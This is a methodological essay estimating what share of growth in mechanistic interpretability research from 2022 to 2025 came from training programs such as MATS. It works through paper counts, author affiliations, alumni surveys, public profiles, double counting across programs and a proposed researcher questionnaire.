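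Repeat submissions explain only a little of the increase. In 2024, the 143 submissions had between 136 and 138 different first authors, if the 6% were nine papers. In 2026, the 801 submissions had between about 675 and 725. The number of first authors therefore grew about fivefold, while submissions grew 5.6-fold. These first authors may not all work in the field, because the count includes anyone who asks an AI system for a paper on circuits and submits the result. This is a reason to prefer accepted papers in any count that runs past 2025.

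Attendance is an even looser measure of the number of interpretability researchers. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that over 600 people attended the NeurIPS 2025 edition. NeurIPS is one of the largest AI conferences, so people from other fields could walk in out of curiosity.

### Two communities, one label

All of these counts depend on who uses the word "mechanistic", and its use changed between 2022 and 2025. Saphra and Wiegreffe list four meanings: the narrow one (reverse-engineering), two loose ones (work by the community, or all interpretability work), and any description of a network's internals.

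They trace the two loose meanings to the split between academics in natural language processing and the newer community, whose members came from outside that field, often because they worried about existential risk. When members of the newer community began to appear at academic conferences, some established researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known results. The two groups' methods overlapped so much that it became hard to say which work was mechanistic. For example, in his 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but did not class a well-known model-editing paper that used it as mechanistic.

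The academics then began using the newer name themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe, both academic interpretability researchers, point to the incentives: students were asking to work on mechanistic interpretability, and charities had given millions in grants for it. They don't count how many people changed their label, but the boundary between the two communities has clearly blurred. In 2025, BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* listed 28 full papers at the older community's workshop, including a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, a tool the newer community had made popular.

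A keyword count treats academics who relabeled their work as new entrants. This can substantially lower the participation share, making training programs look less important than they were and universities more important. In an invented example, a search for "mechanistic interpretability" finds 20 authors in 2022 and 120 in 2025, and 35 of the 100 additional authors attended a training program. The participation share appears to be 35%. But if 30 of the other additional authors had already published research on the inside of networks by 2022, under names like probing or neuron analysis, they belong in the baseline. The baseline rises to 50, net growth falls to 70, and the participation share becomes 35 ÷ 70 = 50%.

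Late publication causes a similar error with the opposite effect, because the newer community began on blogs and forums. Someone who posted interpretability research on the Alignment Forum in 2022 but published their first conference paper in 2024 is counted as a new researcher, despite already being one in 2022. If ten of the 35 program graduates were in that position, they also belong in the baseline. Growth is then 60, including 25 graduates, and their share drops to 42%.

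A fairly simple test for both errors is to search for earlier interpretability work, whatever it was called, by all authors who seem new. The older vocabulary includes probing, attention analysis, neuron analysis and representational similarity, and the older venues include BlackboxNLP and the interpretability track at ACL. The newer community's work can be found on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and company blogs. Authors who had met the threshold by the end of 2022 were already in the field, and the rest are real entrants.

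The threshold has to match the one in the main count. Otherwise, a translation researcher who published one paper about attention in 2019 would count as a veteran, even though she moved into interpretability in 2024. A forum post can count as a paper if it reports an experiment, but comments and reading lists cannot.

Software can do some of this searching. Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to assign papers to subject tracks from their titles and abstracts. On two sets of papers with known labels, it distinguished interpretability from other tracks with 78% and 88% accuracy. That is good enough for totals, where some errors cancel out, but not for judging individuals. If a classifier wrongly flags one unrelated paper in ten, an author with five unrelated papers has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of seeming to have worked on interpretability already. A person should therefore read every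 abstract that would move an author into the baseline.

### What an affiliation can show

Most papers list each author's employer or university, so authors can be sorted into universities, companies, nonprofits and independents. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) used affiliations extracted from the PDFs of 20,549 papers to identify those written jointly by companies and universities. The papers came from two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. Academics led most of the joint papers.

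That result is a reason to code each author separately. Labeling a whole paper "company" because one author works at a company would credit companies with a lot of university work. In computer vision, companies made up about a quarter of all affiliations in 2019 but contributed to more than 40% of the papers.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how the coding works. It is a large joint paper with authors from most of the organizations in the field. Of the first 21 authors, six list a company as their affiliation (Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the start-up Leap Laboratories), nine list a nonprofit such as Apollo Research or EleutherAI, and five list a university. The remaining author, Joseph Miller, lists MATS.

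Nandi Schoots lists two London universities and is easy to classify because both have the same code. People with posts at both a university and a company are harder to classify, and they have become more common. The share of computer vision authors with both kinds of affiliation rose from under 1% to 9% in about a decade. A reasonable rule is to count half a person in each sector, which keeps the total right and avoids choosing one sector when the paper gives no basis for the choice.

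The affiliation listed on a paper may be where the author did the research or where she had moved by the time it came out. A footnote to Sharkey and colleagues' author list, for example, marks work done before joining Anthropic. When a footnote shows where the author did the work, the coder should record that place.

Even perfect coding would not show how anyone entered the field, because an affiliation only shows where an author was based at the time of publication. The hypothetical researcher who went from a PhD through MATS to a company might list any of the three on the paper from her fellowship, depending on when it came out and what she preferred. Another fellow with no university post might write "independent". People who went through the same program can therefore be coded in four different ways.

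Counting by affiliation also misses founders who came through training programs. According to MATS, a scholar from its summer 2024 cohort cofounded Decode Research, an interpretability organization. A paper from Decode will normally list Decode as the affiliation, so its authors will count as nonprofit researchers whether or not they came through MATS.

A program's name on a paper is therefore useful evidence of participation, but its absence means very little. The number of authors who list a program is at best a lower limit on participation, so one in 21 is not an estimate of how many of those authors attended MATS. Even the lower limit needs checking, since some authors who list a program may be staff rather than fellows. Finding participants who don't list a program requires comparing the author list with program records or the authors' career histories.

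Saphra and Wiegreffe ran into the same limit when they divided papers between the two communities. They sorted the papers by whether the lead authors had come in through the AI safety community or had close ties to the academic language conferences. They had to rely on their own knowledge of the field because the addresses on the papers would not have shown this.

### The count that nobody has published

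Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of interpretability authors by affiliation for 2022 to 2025. The large studies of affiliations treat AI as a whole or divide it into broad subfields, and the studies of interpretability count papers. But much of what such a breakdown would need is already public. Khanbayov and Kurban have released their topic label for every paper, and Mosbach and colleagues their data and code.

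The missing analysis would use interpretability papers from 2016 to 2025 to show what people were doing before 2022. It would cover ACL, EMNLP, BlackboxNLP, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the mechanistic interpretability workshops, and would treat preprints, company research pages and forum posts separately. Two people would independently judge whether each paper in a sample met the definition of interpretability, and publish how often they disagreed.

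The main product would be a table with one row per author, containing:

- the date of the author's first interpretability work under any name, and of the first that used the word "mechanistic";
- the number of interpretability papers in 2021–22 and in 2024–25, and how many of them had this person as first author;
- the affiliation on the first interpretability paper and on the latest one;
- any training program that the author attended before that first work, with the source of this information.

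The affiliations on each researcher's first and latest papers are both necessary because people move. If 20 researchers leave universities for companies between 2022 and 2025, the company total rises by 20 although nobody has entered the field. The first affiliation shows the sector in which each person started publishing, and the latest shows where they are now.

Anyone could use this table to count the active authors at the start and end of the period under each of the three thresholds, exclude relabeled academics and earlier forum writers from the newcomers, and calculate what share of the rest participated in a training program. The result would apply only to people who publish. Program graduates may publish more or less than others, because fellowships encourage a paper at the end while some companies keep results private.

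Checking names, earlier papers and program records by hand is tedious but manageable. At 15 minutes per author, 400 authors would take about 100 hours.

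## Following program graduates into jobs

A table of authors would show which interpretability researchers had attended a program. Another approach is to find out where everyone who finished a program works now. This covers graduates who never publish and shows how many have left the field. However, programs usually report how many of their graduates work in AI safety, not how many work in interpretability.

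### Sources and the numbers they need

Alumni surveys can collect details that only the graduate knows, such as how she divides her week between topics, but many graduates don't answer. Public profiles, mostly on LinkedIn, cover some of the people who ignore surveys. They miss anyone who has no profile or leaves the program off it, and a job title such as "research engineer" rarely reveals the topic. Program records provide a complete starting list of participants, with their dates, mentors and projects. But the records stop when the program ends unless staff keep looking people up, and outsiders usually can't see them.

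A follow-up based on any of these sources needs four numbers:

- all graduates of the cohorts in question;
- the graduates it reached, meaning those whose current work it shows;
- how many of those reached work in AI safety;
- how many of those reached work in interpretability.

The number of people missing from the source can't be known without the total number of graduates. If the source also lacks the number in interpretability, the result covers AI safety as a whole and is little help in estimating the participation share in interpretability.

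### The MATS survey of 2024

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the graduates of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of those, 56 people (78%) were working on AI safety in one of two ways: 49% were working or interning on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or AI control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

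With 72 responses, a 46% response rate implies about 157 graduates (72 ÷ 0.46). Cohort sizes roughly confirm this. In "Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community", a January 2026 interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Ryan Kidd of MATS, who took part in the pilot, recalled that it had about five participants. The next three cohorts had 31, 58 and 60 fellows, which brings the total to about 154.

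The survey therefore leaves about 85 graduates unaccounted for. The share of all graduates in alignment work is:

true share = response rate × share among respondents + (1 − response rate) × share among non-respondents

Only the last term is unknown, and it can be anything from 0% to 100%.

| Share of the 85 non-respondents in alignment work | Share of all 157 graduates |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 39% (half the respondents' share) | 57% |
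| 78% (the same as the respondents) | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 90%, though neither extreme is likely. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, which suggests the true share is below 78%, but some graduates may not have responded because they were busy with alignment research.

MATS could have narrowed the range with little effort by looking up a random sample of the non-respondents. A sample of 30 of the 85 would give a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points either way on the share of all graduates, which would shrink the range from 54 points to 20 or less.

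The 78% also depends on a broad definition of alignment work that includes interns and independent researchers, whose funding may run out within months. One respondent described their current work as "Working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp", which is another training program. Under the counting rules used here, attending a training program does not by itself count as joining the field.

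A smaller follow-up shows how much the result depends on what counts as working in AI safety. MATS offers a four-month extension to fellows who want to continue their research, and 36 people from the winter 2023–24 cohort took part. About five months after it ended, MATS obtained information on 18 of them. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, another four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three had no paid position. The share in AI safety is therefore 61% if only full-time work counts, or 83% if any safety-related work does. Because there is no information on the other 18, the full-time share for all 36 could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

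These fellows had already passed a second selection, since MATS required their mentor's endorsement and independent funding. Even so, a third of those it reached were doing independent research, and MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so. MATS's summary gives the share at technical safety organizations as 6%, but the body of its report gives about 17%. The larger figure is probably right, because with it the categories add up to 18 people, counting the co-founder of Decode Research.

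### Later figures from MATS

Kidd gave a higher figure in the January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He said MATS had supported 446 fellows by then, and that 80% of them had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety and about 98% were employed in some capacity. He added that the 80% includes independent researchers with grants, so "permanent" is too strong.

He didn't say how MATS got these figures. MATS said in its 2024 survey report that it was looking up where each graduate worked, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. If the 80% comes from such a search of all 446 people, it is much better evidence than the survey, because it doesn't depend on graduates responding. Another survey would still have that problem.

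Comparing it with the 2024 result gives a rough check. For 80% of the first 157 graduates to be in the field, 82% of the non-respondents would have to be there, a slightly higher share than among the respondents. That would be surprising, though not impossible. Later cohorts may have done better, or MATS may have used a looser definition of AI safety.

As of autumn 2026, MATS claims on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", but gives no method or total. If the total is the same 446, this differs from Kidd's figure by about 22 people. They may have left the field, or MATS may have changed its categories, so the two figures do not establish a decline.

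A survey from the third quarter of 2025 looks more detailed but is hard to use. MATS presents it on an unsigned page of a website about its selection process. According to a warning on the page, the 123 respondents chose to take part and were mostly engaged and successful alumni. The table covers 106 of them and shows between 83% and 100% of each cohort at AI safety organizations, which works out to about 101 people, or 95%. But the summary below the table gives the range as "50–80%+".

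The same table places about 86 of the 106 at frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models), including all 18 from the latest group. For that to be true, at least 81 people would have to work at both an AI safety organization and a frontier company. A company's safety team might count as both, but such a large overlap makes it doubtful that the columns show current employers. About a third of the people in the table also came from the summer 2025 program and its extension, so they had barely had time to find jobs. Until MATS explains the table, its placement figures should not be used in an estimate.

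### Public profiles

To follow graduates without surveying them, Christopher Clay compiled 647 public profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, of people who had attended at least one of nine AI safety and governance fellowships. MATS had the most, with 218, followed by GovAI, an AI governance program, with 118. He found that about 80% of the 647 were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits.

Clay calls this result preliminary. He used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety, without formally defining the term. The profiles also include people still in a fellowship. He estimated that another 4.5%, around 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside their safety teams.

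The profiles also have a non-response problem, because they cover only people who mention the fellowship online. Clay thinks he found between a third and half of all alumni. If he found half, the true share working in AI safety is between 40% and 90%, and if he found a third, it is between 27% and 93%. One reader compared the 218 MATS profiles with the program's 446 alumni and suspected that many of the missing people had left AI safety and no longer thought the fellowship worth listing. The reader thought it possible, but less likely, that others had stopped listing it because they had become senior enough not to need it.

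The agreement between Clay's 80% and Kidd's figure is weaker support than it seems, because about a third of Clay's profiles are from MATS and both figures rest on loose definitions. At least 190 of Clay's profiles come from governance fellowships, whose graduates rarely go into interpretability.

| Source | All graduates | Reached | In AI safety | In interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | About 157 | 72 | 56 (78%) | – |
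| MATS extension, late 2024 | 36 | 18 | 11 full-time (61%) | – |
| MATS survey, 2025 | – | 123 | Contradictory | – |
| Kidd, January 2026 | 446 | – | About 357 (80%) | – |
| MATS website, 2026 | – | – | 75% | – |
| Clay, nine fellowships | About 1,300 to 1,900 | 647 | About 520 (80%) | – |

(A dash means that the source gives no number.)

### One person on several alumni lists

Clay's data are more useful for measuring how far the programs overlap. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had attended at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 afterwards, so 13 must have done both.

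Someone who added up alumni lists would therefore count these 647 people at least 799 times (647 + 152), which is 23% too many. The real overlap is probably larger, because people often leave less selective programs off their profiles.

For interpretability, the overlap between MATS and the programs that feed into it matters most. Clay found 13 people who moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. If these are all different people, they make up 29 of the 218 MATS profiles, or 13%. At that rate, about 59 of the 446 MATS fellows would also be on one of the other three lists.

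Adding the programs' lists of graduates inflates the participation share, because people who attended more than one program are counted more than once. In an invented example, MATS has 100 graduates working in interpretability, and SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA together have 60, of whom 20 also attended MATS. The total is 100 + 60 − 20 = 140 people. If the field grew by 200 people and all 140 are part of that growth, the participation share is 70%, whereas adding the lists would give 80%.

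Subtracting the overlap requires names or a shared identifier, because totals don't show who is on both lists. Clay's table can't replace a matched list, because some people who attended both GovAI and IAPS, an AI policy institute, are evidently missing from one of the rows. Clay reports nine links between the two, but the IAPS row has only four people who attended any other fellowship. The 18-person difference between the sum of the nine fellowship rows (665) and his total (647) may therefore not include everyone who was counted twice.

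Double counting can also happen within a program. MATS numbers its extensions as separate cohorts, so adding the 36 fellows in the winter 2023–24 extension to the 63 in the main program gives 99 places for 63 people. Some fellows also return for a second main program. A commenter on Clay's results said they make up about 10% of each cohort on average. If the 446 is a sum of cohort sizes, it may represent only about 400 people.

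### From AI safety to interpretability

None of these sources shows how many graduates work in interpretability, and knowing a graduate's employer isn't enough to tell. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey was about to join an Anthropic team that builds deliberately misbehaving models, which may not be interpretability work. Another planned to "figure out how to decompose neural networks into parts", which is clearly interpretability. MATS said that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those continuing in research, but gave no number.

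Projects during the program are better documented. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, 52% of the fellows' presentations featured interpretability research, which filled the first day of a two-day symposium. Mechanistic interpretability featured in 37%. MATS considered this too much and planned to admit fewer fellows in that area and more in others, such as evaluations and control.

The share had fallen by January 2026, when Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that interpretability made up about 26% of the current program. He was answering a question about mentors, so this may be the share of mentors, not of fellows. Either way, applying the 52% to every cohort would overstate how many interpretability researchers MATS has trained.

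Graduates may also change topics after their projects. Marius Hobbhahn published work on mechanistic interpretability, according to MATS's *Kay Kozaronek*, a page that describes the winter 2022–23 cohort. He then founded Apollo Research, which McAleese's table of organizations lists under evaluations. Others may have moved from a different topic into interpretability. To find out, someone would have to check each graduate's latest papers or job description, which would supply the column missing from the table above.

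A partial check is to start with organizations and look for program graduates among their founders. Three of the ten interpretability organizations in McAleese's table (Decode Research, Timaeus and Simplex) have a founder who came through MATS. Kidd mentions Timaeus and Simplex as examples of graduates developing their own research directions. The three organizations have 12 of the 122 full-time equivalents across all ten. Some of those 12 may be hires who never attended a program, so the figure isn't a count of researchers MATS trained. MATS graduates also work at the larger organizations, but the table doesn't show how many.

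### Neel Nanda's stream

The most promising group to trace is Neel Nanda's mentees, because he works on mechanistic interpretability and takes most of them through MATS. In 2025, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said that Nanda had mentored about 50 people over four years. He thought that seven of them were "doing important work at frontier AI companies" and that several others held important government or regulatory roles. Nanda's MATS profile page, *Neel Nanda*, also gives the number of his alumni as about 50.

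The seven are 14% of the group, but this is not the share who work in interpretability. Wiblin did not name them or say what they work on. His description would fit a former mentee who tests models for dangerous abilities as well as one on Nanda's own team. The other 43 may include many interpretability researchers at universities, nonprofits and start-ups, along with people who have left. So the number in interpretability could in principle be anywhere from zero to 50.

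Fifty people are enough to affect the estimate. If half of them worked in interpretability by 2025 (an invented fraction), that would be 25 people in a field whose safety-related part grew by roughly 90 to 205 full-time equivalents. Checking all 50 would take about 13 hours at 15 minutes each, and would improve the estimate enough to be worth the time.

His mentees are only some of the interpretability fellows at MATS. In winter 2023–24, ten of the 63 fellows were in his stream. If each fellow gave one presentation, about 33 fellows gave presentations that featured interpretability, so more than 20 of them had other mentors. Lee Sharkey, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus also mentored in that cohort.

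MATS's totals also leave out some people who trained in Nanda's stream. That winter, he accepted 30 people into a month-long online course in mechanistic interpretability and chose ten of them for the main program. Another 14 took the course knowing they could not continue, so 34 people trained in interpretability without becoming fellows.

Kidd estimates that roughly 200 to 300 people across all the programs attended only the training, and his total of 446 excludes them. They should count toward the participation share, since a month-long course is a training program. The number who went on to interpretability research is unknown. Leaving them out makes the participation share too low, especially for interpretability, because Nanda's course taught it.

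### A rough number for MATS

The available figures allow a rough estimate of how many MATS fellows worked in interpretability at the end of 2025. The estimate is the number of fellows multiplied by the share still in AI safety, the share who did an interpretability project, and the share of that group who stayed with the topic.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellows | 446 | 446 | 446 |
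| Working in AI safety | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| Did an interpretability project | 26% | 39% | 52% |
| Still work on interpretability | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Fellows in interpretability | 43 | 101 | 186 |

The range for projects runs from the January 2026 share to the winter 2023–24 share. The middle values for projects and AI safety are the midpoints of their ranges. The shares of people who stayed with the topic are assumptions, because nobody has published those figures. The calculation also assumes that interpretability fellows remain in AI safety as often as other fellows, and that nobody moves into interpretability from another topic.

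The high figure is hard to believe because it would make MATS fellows almost two-thirds of the field in 2025, even using the highest count of 289 full-time equivalents. The middle figure could also be too high, because MATS has not explained its placement rates. It would fall from 101 to 74 if only 57% of fellows worked in AI safety, as in the example where non-respondents to the 2024 survey were half as likely as respondents to be in the field.

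The participation share should exclude some of these people. The pilot and the summer 2022 cohort had about 36 fellows, and those already working in interpretability by the end of 2022 belong in the baseline. The share should also exclude later fellows who worked in the field before joining MATS. Any repeat participants in the 446 should be counted only once, and the resulting total still has to be converted to full-time equivalents.

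### The other programs

For the remaining programs, even a rough calculation like this one isn't possible. ARENA, SPAR and AI Safety Camp do not appear to have published how many of their graduates work in interpretability. The same is true of LASR Labs, a London program in which small teams write a research paper, and of Anthropic's fellowship for people moving into AI safety research.

A program's curriculum is a poor substitute for data on the jobs its graduates took. ARENA covers mechanistic interpretability, but engineers can use what they learn there in many other jobs. SPAR and AI Safety Camp projects cover a wide range of topics. Redwood Research's REMIX is the exception because it trained people only for interpretability, so everyone who attended had at least started in the field. There appears to be no published record of how many stayed.

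Many graduates of the smaller programs went on to MATS and are already counted there, so these programs add only the graduates who entered interpretability without attending MATS. A program with 100 graduates in the field adds 60 to the participation count if the other 40 were also MATS fellows. No published source reports how many of any program's graduates entered the field without MATS, so anyone making an estimate has to assume the smaller programs' contribution or look up their participants by name.

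## Asking current researchers how they entered

Asking current interpretability researchers how they entered the field doesn't require any program's alumni list. One question about past programs covers MATS, ARENA and the smaller schemes together. This method counts each researcher once, even if they attended several programs, and includes researchers who never attended one.

Asking current researchers shows what share of the field attended a program, while following graduates shows what share of them ended up in the field. If 200 people finish a program and 50 of them now work in a field of 250, then 25% of the graduates are in the field, and those 50 make up 20% of it. The estimate needs the share of the field, restricted to people who entered from 2022 to 2025.

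That figure nearly equals the participation share, and differs only because some people have left the field. Suppose a survey in late 2025 reaches all 300 people in a field that had 100 at the end of 2022. Of the 300, 220 are newcomers, and 88 of those (40%) attended a program first. The other 80 were already in the field in 2022, so the survey misses 20 of the original 100, who have since left. If none of those 20 had attended a program, the number of program graduates in the field rose by 88, which is 44% of the net growth of 200. If all 20 had attended one, the number rose by 68, or 34% of net growth. Most of today's programs were new or didn't exist in 2022, so the true share would probably be closer to 44%.

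### Where the names come from

The answers can come from a survey or from coding public career histories, which means reading CVs, profiles and program pages and recording what each person had done before their first interpretability work. Both methods need a list of names, and a bad list can distort the results more than a badly worded question can.

Workshop authors are easy to list, but how they entered the field varies by workshop. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop draws more people from training programs, because fellows often have a paper to submit when their program ends, while BlackboxNLP draws more from universities.

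Team pages cover companies and nonprofits well but omit independent researchers, which biases the estimate toward direct hiring. Adding the pages of university groups brings in doctoral students and raises the university share.

Samples drawn from community mailing lists and forums probably overrepresent program alumni the most, because programs recruit there and their alumni stay on. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom answered posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Respondents who named their organization listed 24, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and the Astra Fellowship. Only two universities appear under their own names, and Google DeepMind doesn't appear. About 60% of the researchers had been involved for less than two years. An open invitation also has no response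 rate, because nobody knows how many eligible people saw it.

A single well-placed announcement can account for much of such a sample. In 2021, AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people into the field, spread a survey as widely as it could. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone who had worked on the survey estimated from the timing of the responses that half of the respondents came from the audience of one YouTuber, Rob Miles.

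The distortion is easy to calculate if the size of each community is known. In a field with 100 academics, 10% of whom attended a program, and 100 people from the newer community, 60% of whom did, the true share who attended is 35%. A sample with four-fifths of its people from the newer community gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes brings the estimate back to 35%, if the people sampled from each group are typical of it.

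The best list would therefore combine several sources, with duplicates removed and each person's community marked. Merging has to come before sampling, because someone on three lists would otherwise have three chances of being selected. A random sample of 100 people from a merged list of 400 would measure a share of 40% to within about 8 percentage points, if everyone answered.

### What existing surveys asked

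No published survey appears to isolate interpretability researchers and ask how they entered the field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of researchers in AI safety and ethics, groups interpretability with model training, alignment and proofs in a single "Technical" category. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, reports participants' years of experience and says that about half held academic positions and over a quarter worked in industry research. None of this shows how participants entered the field.

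Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety, came closer. In 2020 and 2023 it surveyed people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks, which include AI but also threats such as engineered pandemics. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the team that funds training programs, gives the 2023 results. Coefficient Giving asked respondents to name the four most important influences on their current career path, without giving them a list to choose from.

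| Influence | Respondents who named it (of 329) |
|---|---|
| University groups | 82 (25%) |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 (20%) |
| MLAB or REMIX, Redwood Research's two bootcamps | 7 (2%) |
| SERI MATS, as MATS was then known | 6 (2%) |
| AGISF online, an introductory AI safety course | 5 (2%) |

Altogether, 60% named a program or organization that the team was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* appears to cite the same result, but describes it as "over 60%" of several hundred people "in the field" of AI safety. This omits that not all the respondents were in AI safety and that some had not yet started any such work.

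The "university groups" in the table are student clubs for effective altruism or AI safety. The 25% therefore doesn't measure how many people entered through a degree, and it can't be used to compare universities with training programs.

At most 13 respondents, or 4%, named MATS or one of the bootcamps. This share doesn't measure participation either, because someone who attended MATS could still rank a friend, a book and two student clubs above it. The survey also mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and only about 36 people had finished MATS by the end of 2022. The low figure, from 2023, is weak evidence about the field because much of its growth came later.

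The sample biases the results in the opposite direction. Coefficient Giving found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations whose work it wanted to evaluate, and respondents who knew it was running the survey may have thought first of things it funded. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* acknowledges both problems.

The 2020 survey followed a more careful procedure, which Open Philanthropy published in detail. Staff asked advisers in several fields to recommend people with promising careers whom they had noticed since mid-2017. Some of these advisers worked at organizations that the survey asked about. Of the 242 people invited, 217 completed a questionnaire that took around three hours, in return for a $200 payment or donation. The 90% response rate is excellent, almost twice what MATS got from its alumni, but it means only that the answers represent the people invited.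 A linguist who had studied language networks for years without meeting anyone in effective altruism was unlikely to be invited.

Open Philanthropy found that 39% of the respondents held a doctorate or were working on one, so the university route was common even in a group chosen through a funder's contacts. The figure covers biosecurity and community-building as well as AI, so it doesn't show how common that route was in interpretability.

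### Reading career histories

Coding public histories avoids the problem of people who don't answer. The coder should record every route a person took. MATS reports that 48% of the fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort were studying for a degree, so a coder who had to choose between "program" and "university" would be guessing for about half of them.

Clay warns in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* that public profiles often leave out training programs, especially the less competitive ones. Counting everyone without a known program as a non-participant therefore underestimates the share who participated.

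Dropping the unclear cases causes the opposite error. MATS publishes profiles of its former fellows and marks their names on papers, but nobody publishes a list of researchers who never took a course, so the remaining cases will include too many program participants.

A small survey can correct the coding. Suppose a coder finds evidence that 30 of 100 researchers attended a training program, and finds none for the other 70. She writes to a random 35 of those 70, all of them reply, and seven say they attended one. If the same 20% holds for all 70, about 14 of them attended a program, which raises the estimated share from 30% to roughly 44%.

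### The "Open Problems" authors

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) has 29 authors and is a convenient test case. The count below is a first pass through public biographies and program pages. A program counts only if a source shows that it came before the person's first interpretability work. Internships do not count as programs, and a professor who leads a research group counts as having entered through a doctorate.

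| Route before the first interpretability paper | Authors |
|---|---|
| Program only | 0 |
| Program and a doctorate or company job | 1 |
| Doctorate or company job, no program found | 3 |
| Unknown | 25 |
| Total | 29 |

The participation rate is 1 in 29 (3%) if none of the 25 attended a program first, and 26 in 29 (90%) if all of them did. That range is too wide to support any estimate, even though the paper is well known and many of the people on it have public profiles.

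It is often hard to tell whether a researcher attended a training program before or after starting interpretability work. MATS's page *Joseph Bloom* places Bloom, one of the authors, in the winter 2023–24 cohort and mentions his work on two interpretability software packages, but doesn't date his first work in the field. Turner and Cloud, who mentor at MATS, published a photograph of the summer 2024 team that includes another author, Joseph Miller, but their page doesn't date his first interpretability work either. The lower limit rises to three authors, or 10%, if both men attended MATS first. If they were already publishing, MATS helped researchers who had entered by another route.

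Two more of the unknowns appear in MATS's *Winter 2024*, but as mentors. Mentoring in a program isn't evidence of having attended it, and a coder who searches MATS's website for names could easily mistake a mentor for a participant.

Neel Nanda's history shows how much the count depends on what qualifies as a program. He describes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* how he spent a year after his first degree on AI safety internships at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, DeepMind and CHAI. He then joined Anthropic, where Chris Olah mentored him and he found that mechanistic interpretability suited him. The table lists this as a company route. But an internship at a research center can closely resemble a mentorship scheme, and if these internships count as programs, the number of authors with a documented program rises from one to two and the range becomes 7% to 93%.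 Whoever does the count has to decide whether to include such internships before looking at the names.

More searching would shrink the unknown row. Searching for 15 minutes on each of the 25 researchers in it would take about six hours, and university websites would probably show that several of them belong in the doctorate row.

Even a complete count of these 29 people wouldn't describe the field, because they aren't a random sample of it. Apollo Research organized the paper, and people are invited to write about a field's open problems because they already have a reputation in it. They tend to have entered early, before most of the programs existed. Some belong in the 2022 baseline and so aren't part of the growth, and few arrived in 2024 or 2025. This should make program participation look too low. However, many of the authors are Apollo staff, and Apollo has close ties to MATS, which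 has the opposite effect. The size of either effect is unknown, so there is no simple way to correct for them.

### A questionnaire that would settle it

Five questions would be enough, and most researchers could answer them in ten minutes:

1. What was your first piece of interpretability work, under whatever name, and in which month and year did you finish it? Blog posts count if they report an experiment.
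2. How many hours a week do you now spend on interpretability, and how many hours do you work in total?
3. Which AI safety courses, fellowships, mentorship schemes or research internships have you attended as a participant? Please give start and end dates, and include any that you did not finish.
4. Which degree programs or jobs were you in during the two years before your first interpretability work?
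5. When you started your first program, which job offers, PhD places or grants did you already hold, and which of them were for interpretability?

The first question should include a definition of interpretability and examples such as probing and neuron analysis, so that academics who only later called their work interpretability give the date they began it.

Question 3 asks which programs people attended, not how important those programs were, because people can remember attendance and a researcher can check it. It asks for every program because one person can attend several. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Gabriel Wu, now on OpenAI's alignment staff, joined a weekly discussion group at Harvard, went to a long workshop, attended REMIX and applied for an internship at Redwood Research. A form that allowed only one answer would miss most of that. The wording "as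 a participant" excludes mentors. It should also exclude people who only used a program's free materials, since anyone can do ARENA's interpretability exercises at home without enrolling. Those people count as spillover. Listing internships separately from courses and fellowships would let readers calculate the share with or without internships.

Newcomers count toward the participation share if the dates in questions 1 and 3 show that they started a program before finishing their first experiment. Someone who finished her first experiment in March 2023 and started MATS in June doesn't count, because she was already in the field. The hours in question 2 convert the result from people into full-time equivalents, and question 4 shows how often programs and universities shared the same person.

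Question 5 doesn't help establish who participated, but it takes little time to answer while the researcher is already responding. It covers offers in hand because they have dates and are harder to misremember than what the researcher would have done without the program.

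## Would the same people have entered without a program?

The first step in getting from the participation share to the counterfactual share is to subtract the graduates who would have become interpretability researchers anyway. Most of the published evidence on their number consists of participants' own opinions. The most detailed evidence comes from MATS and covers AI safety research in general, with no separate figures for interpretability.

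### Plans for the same winter

At the start of its winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked its fellows what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. These were the most common answers:

| Alternative | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company, outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
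| Taking classes | 13% |

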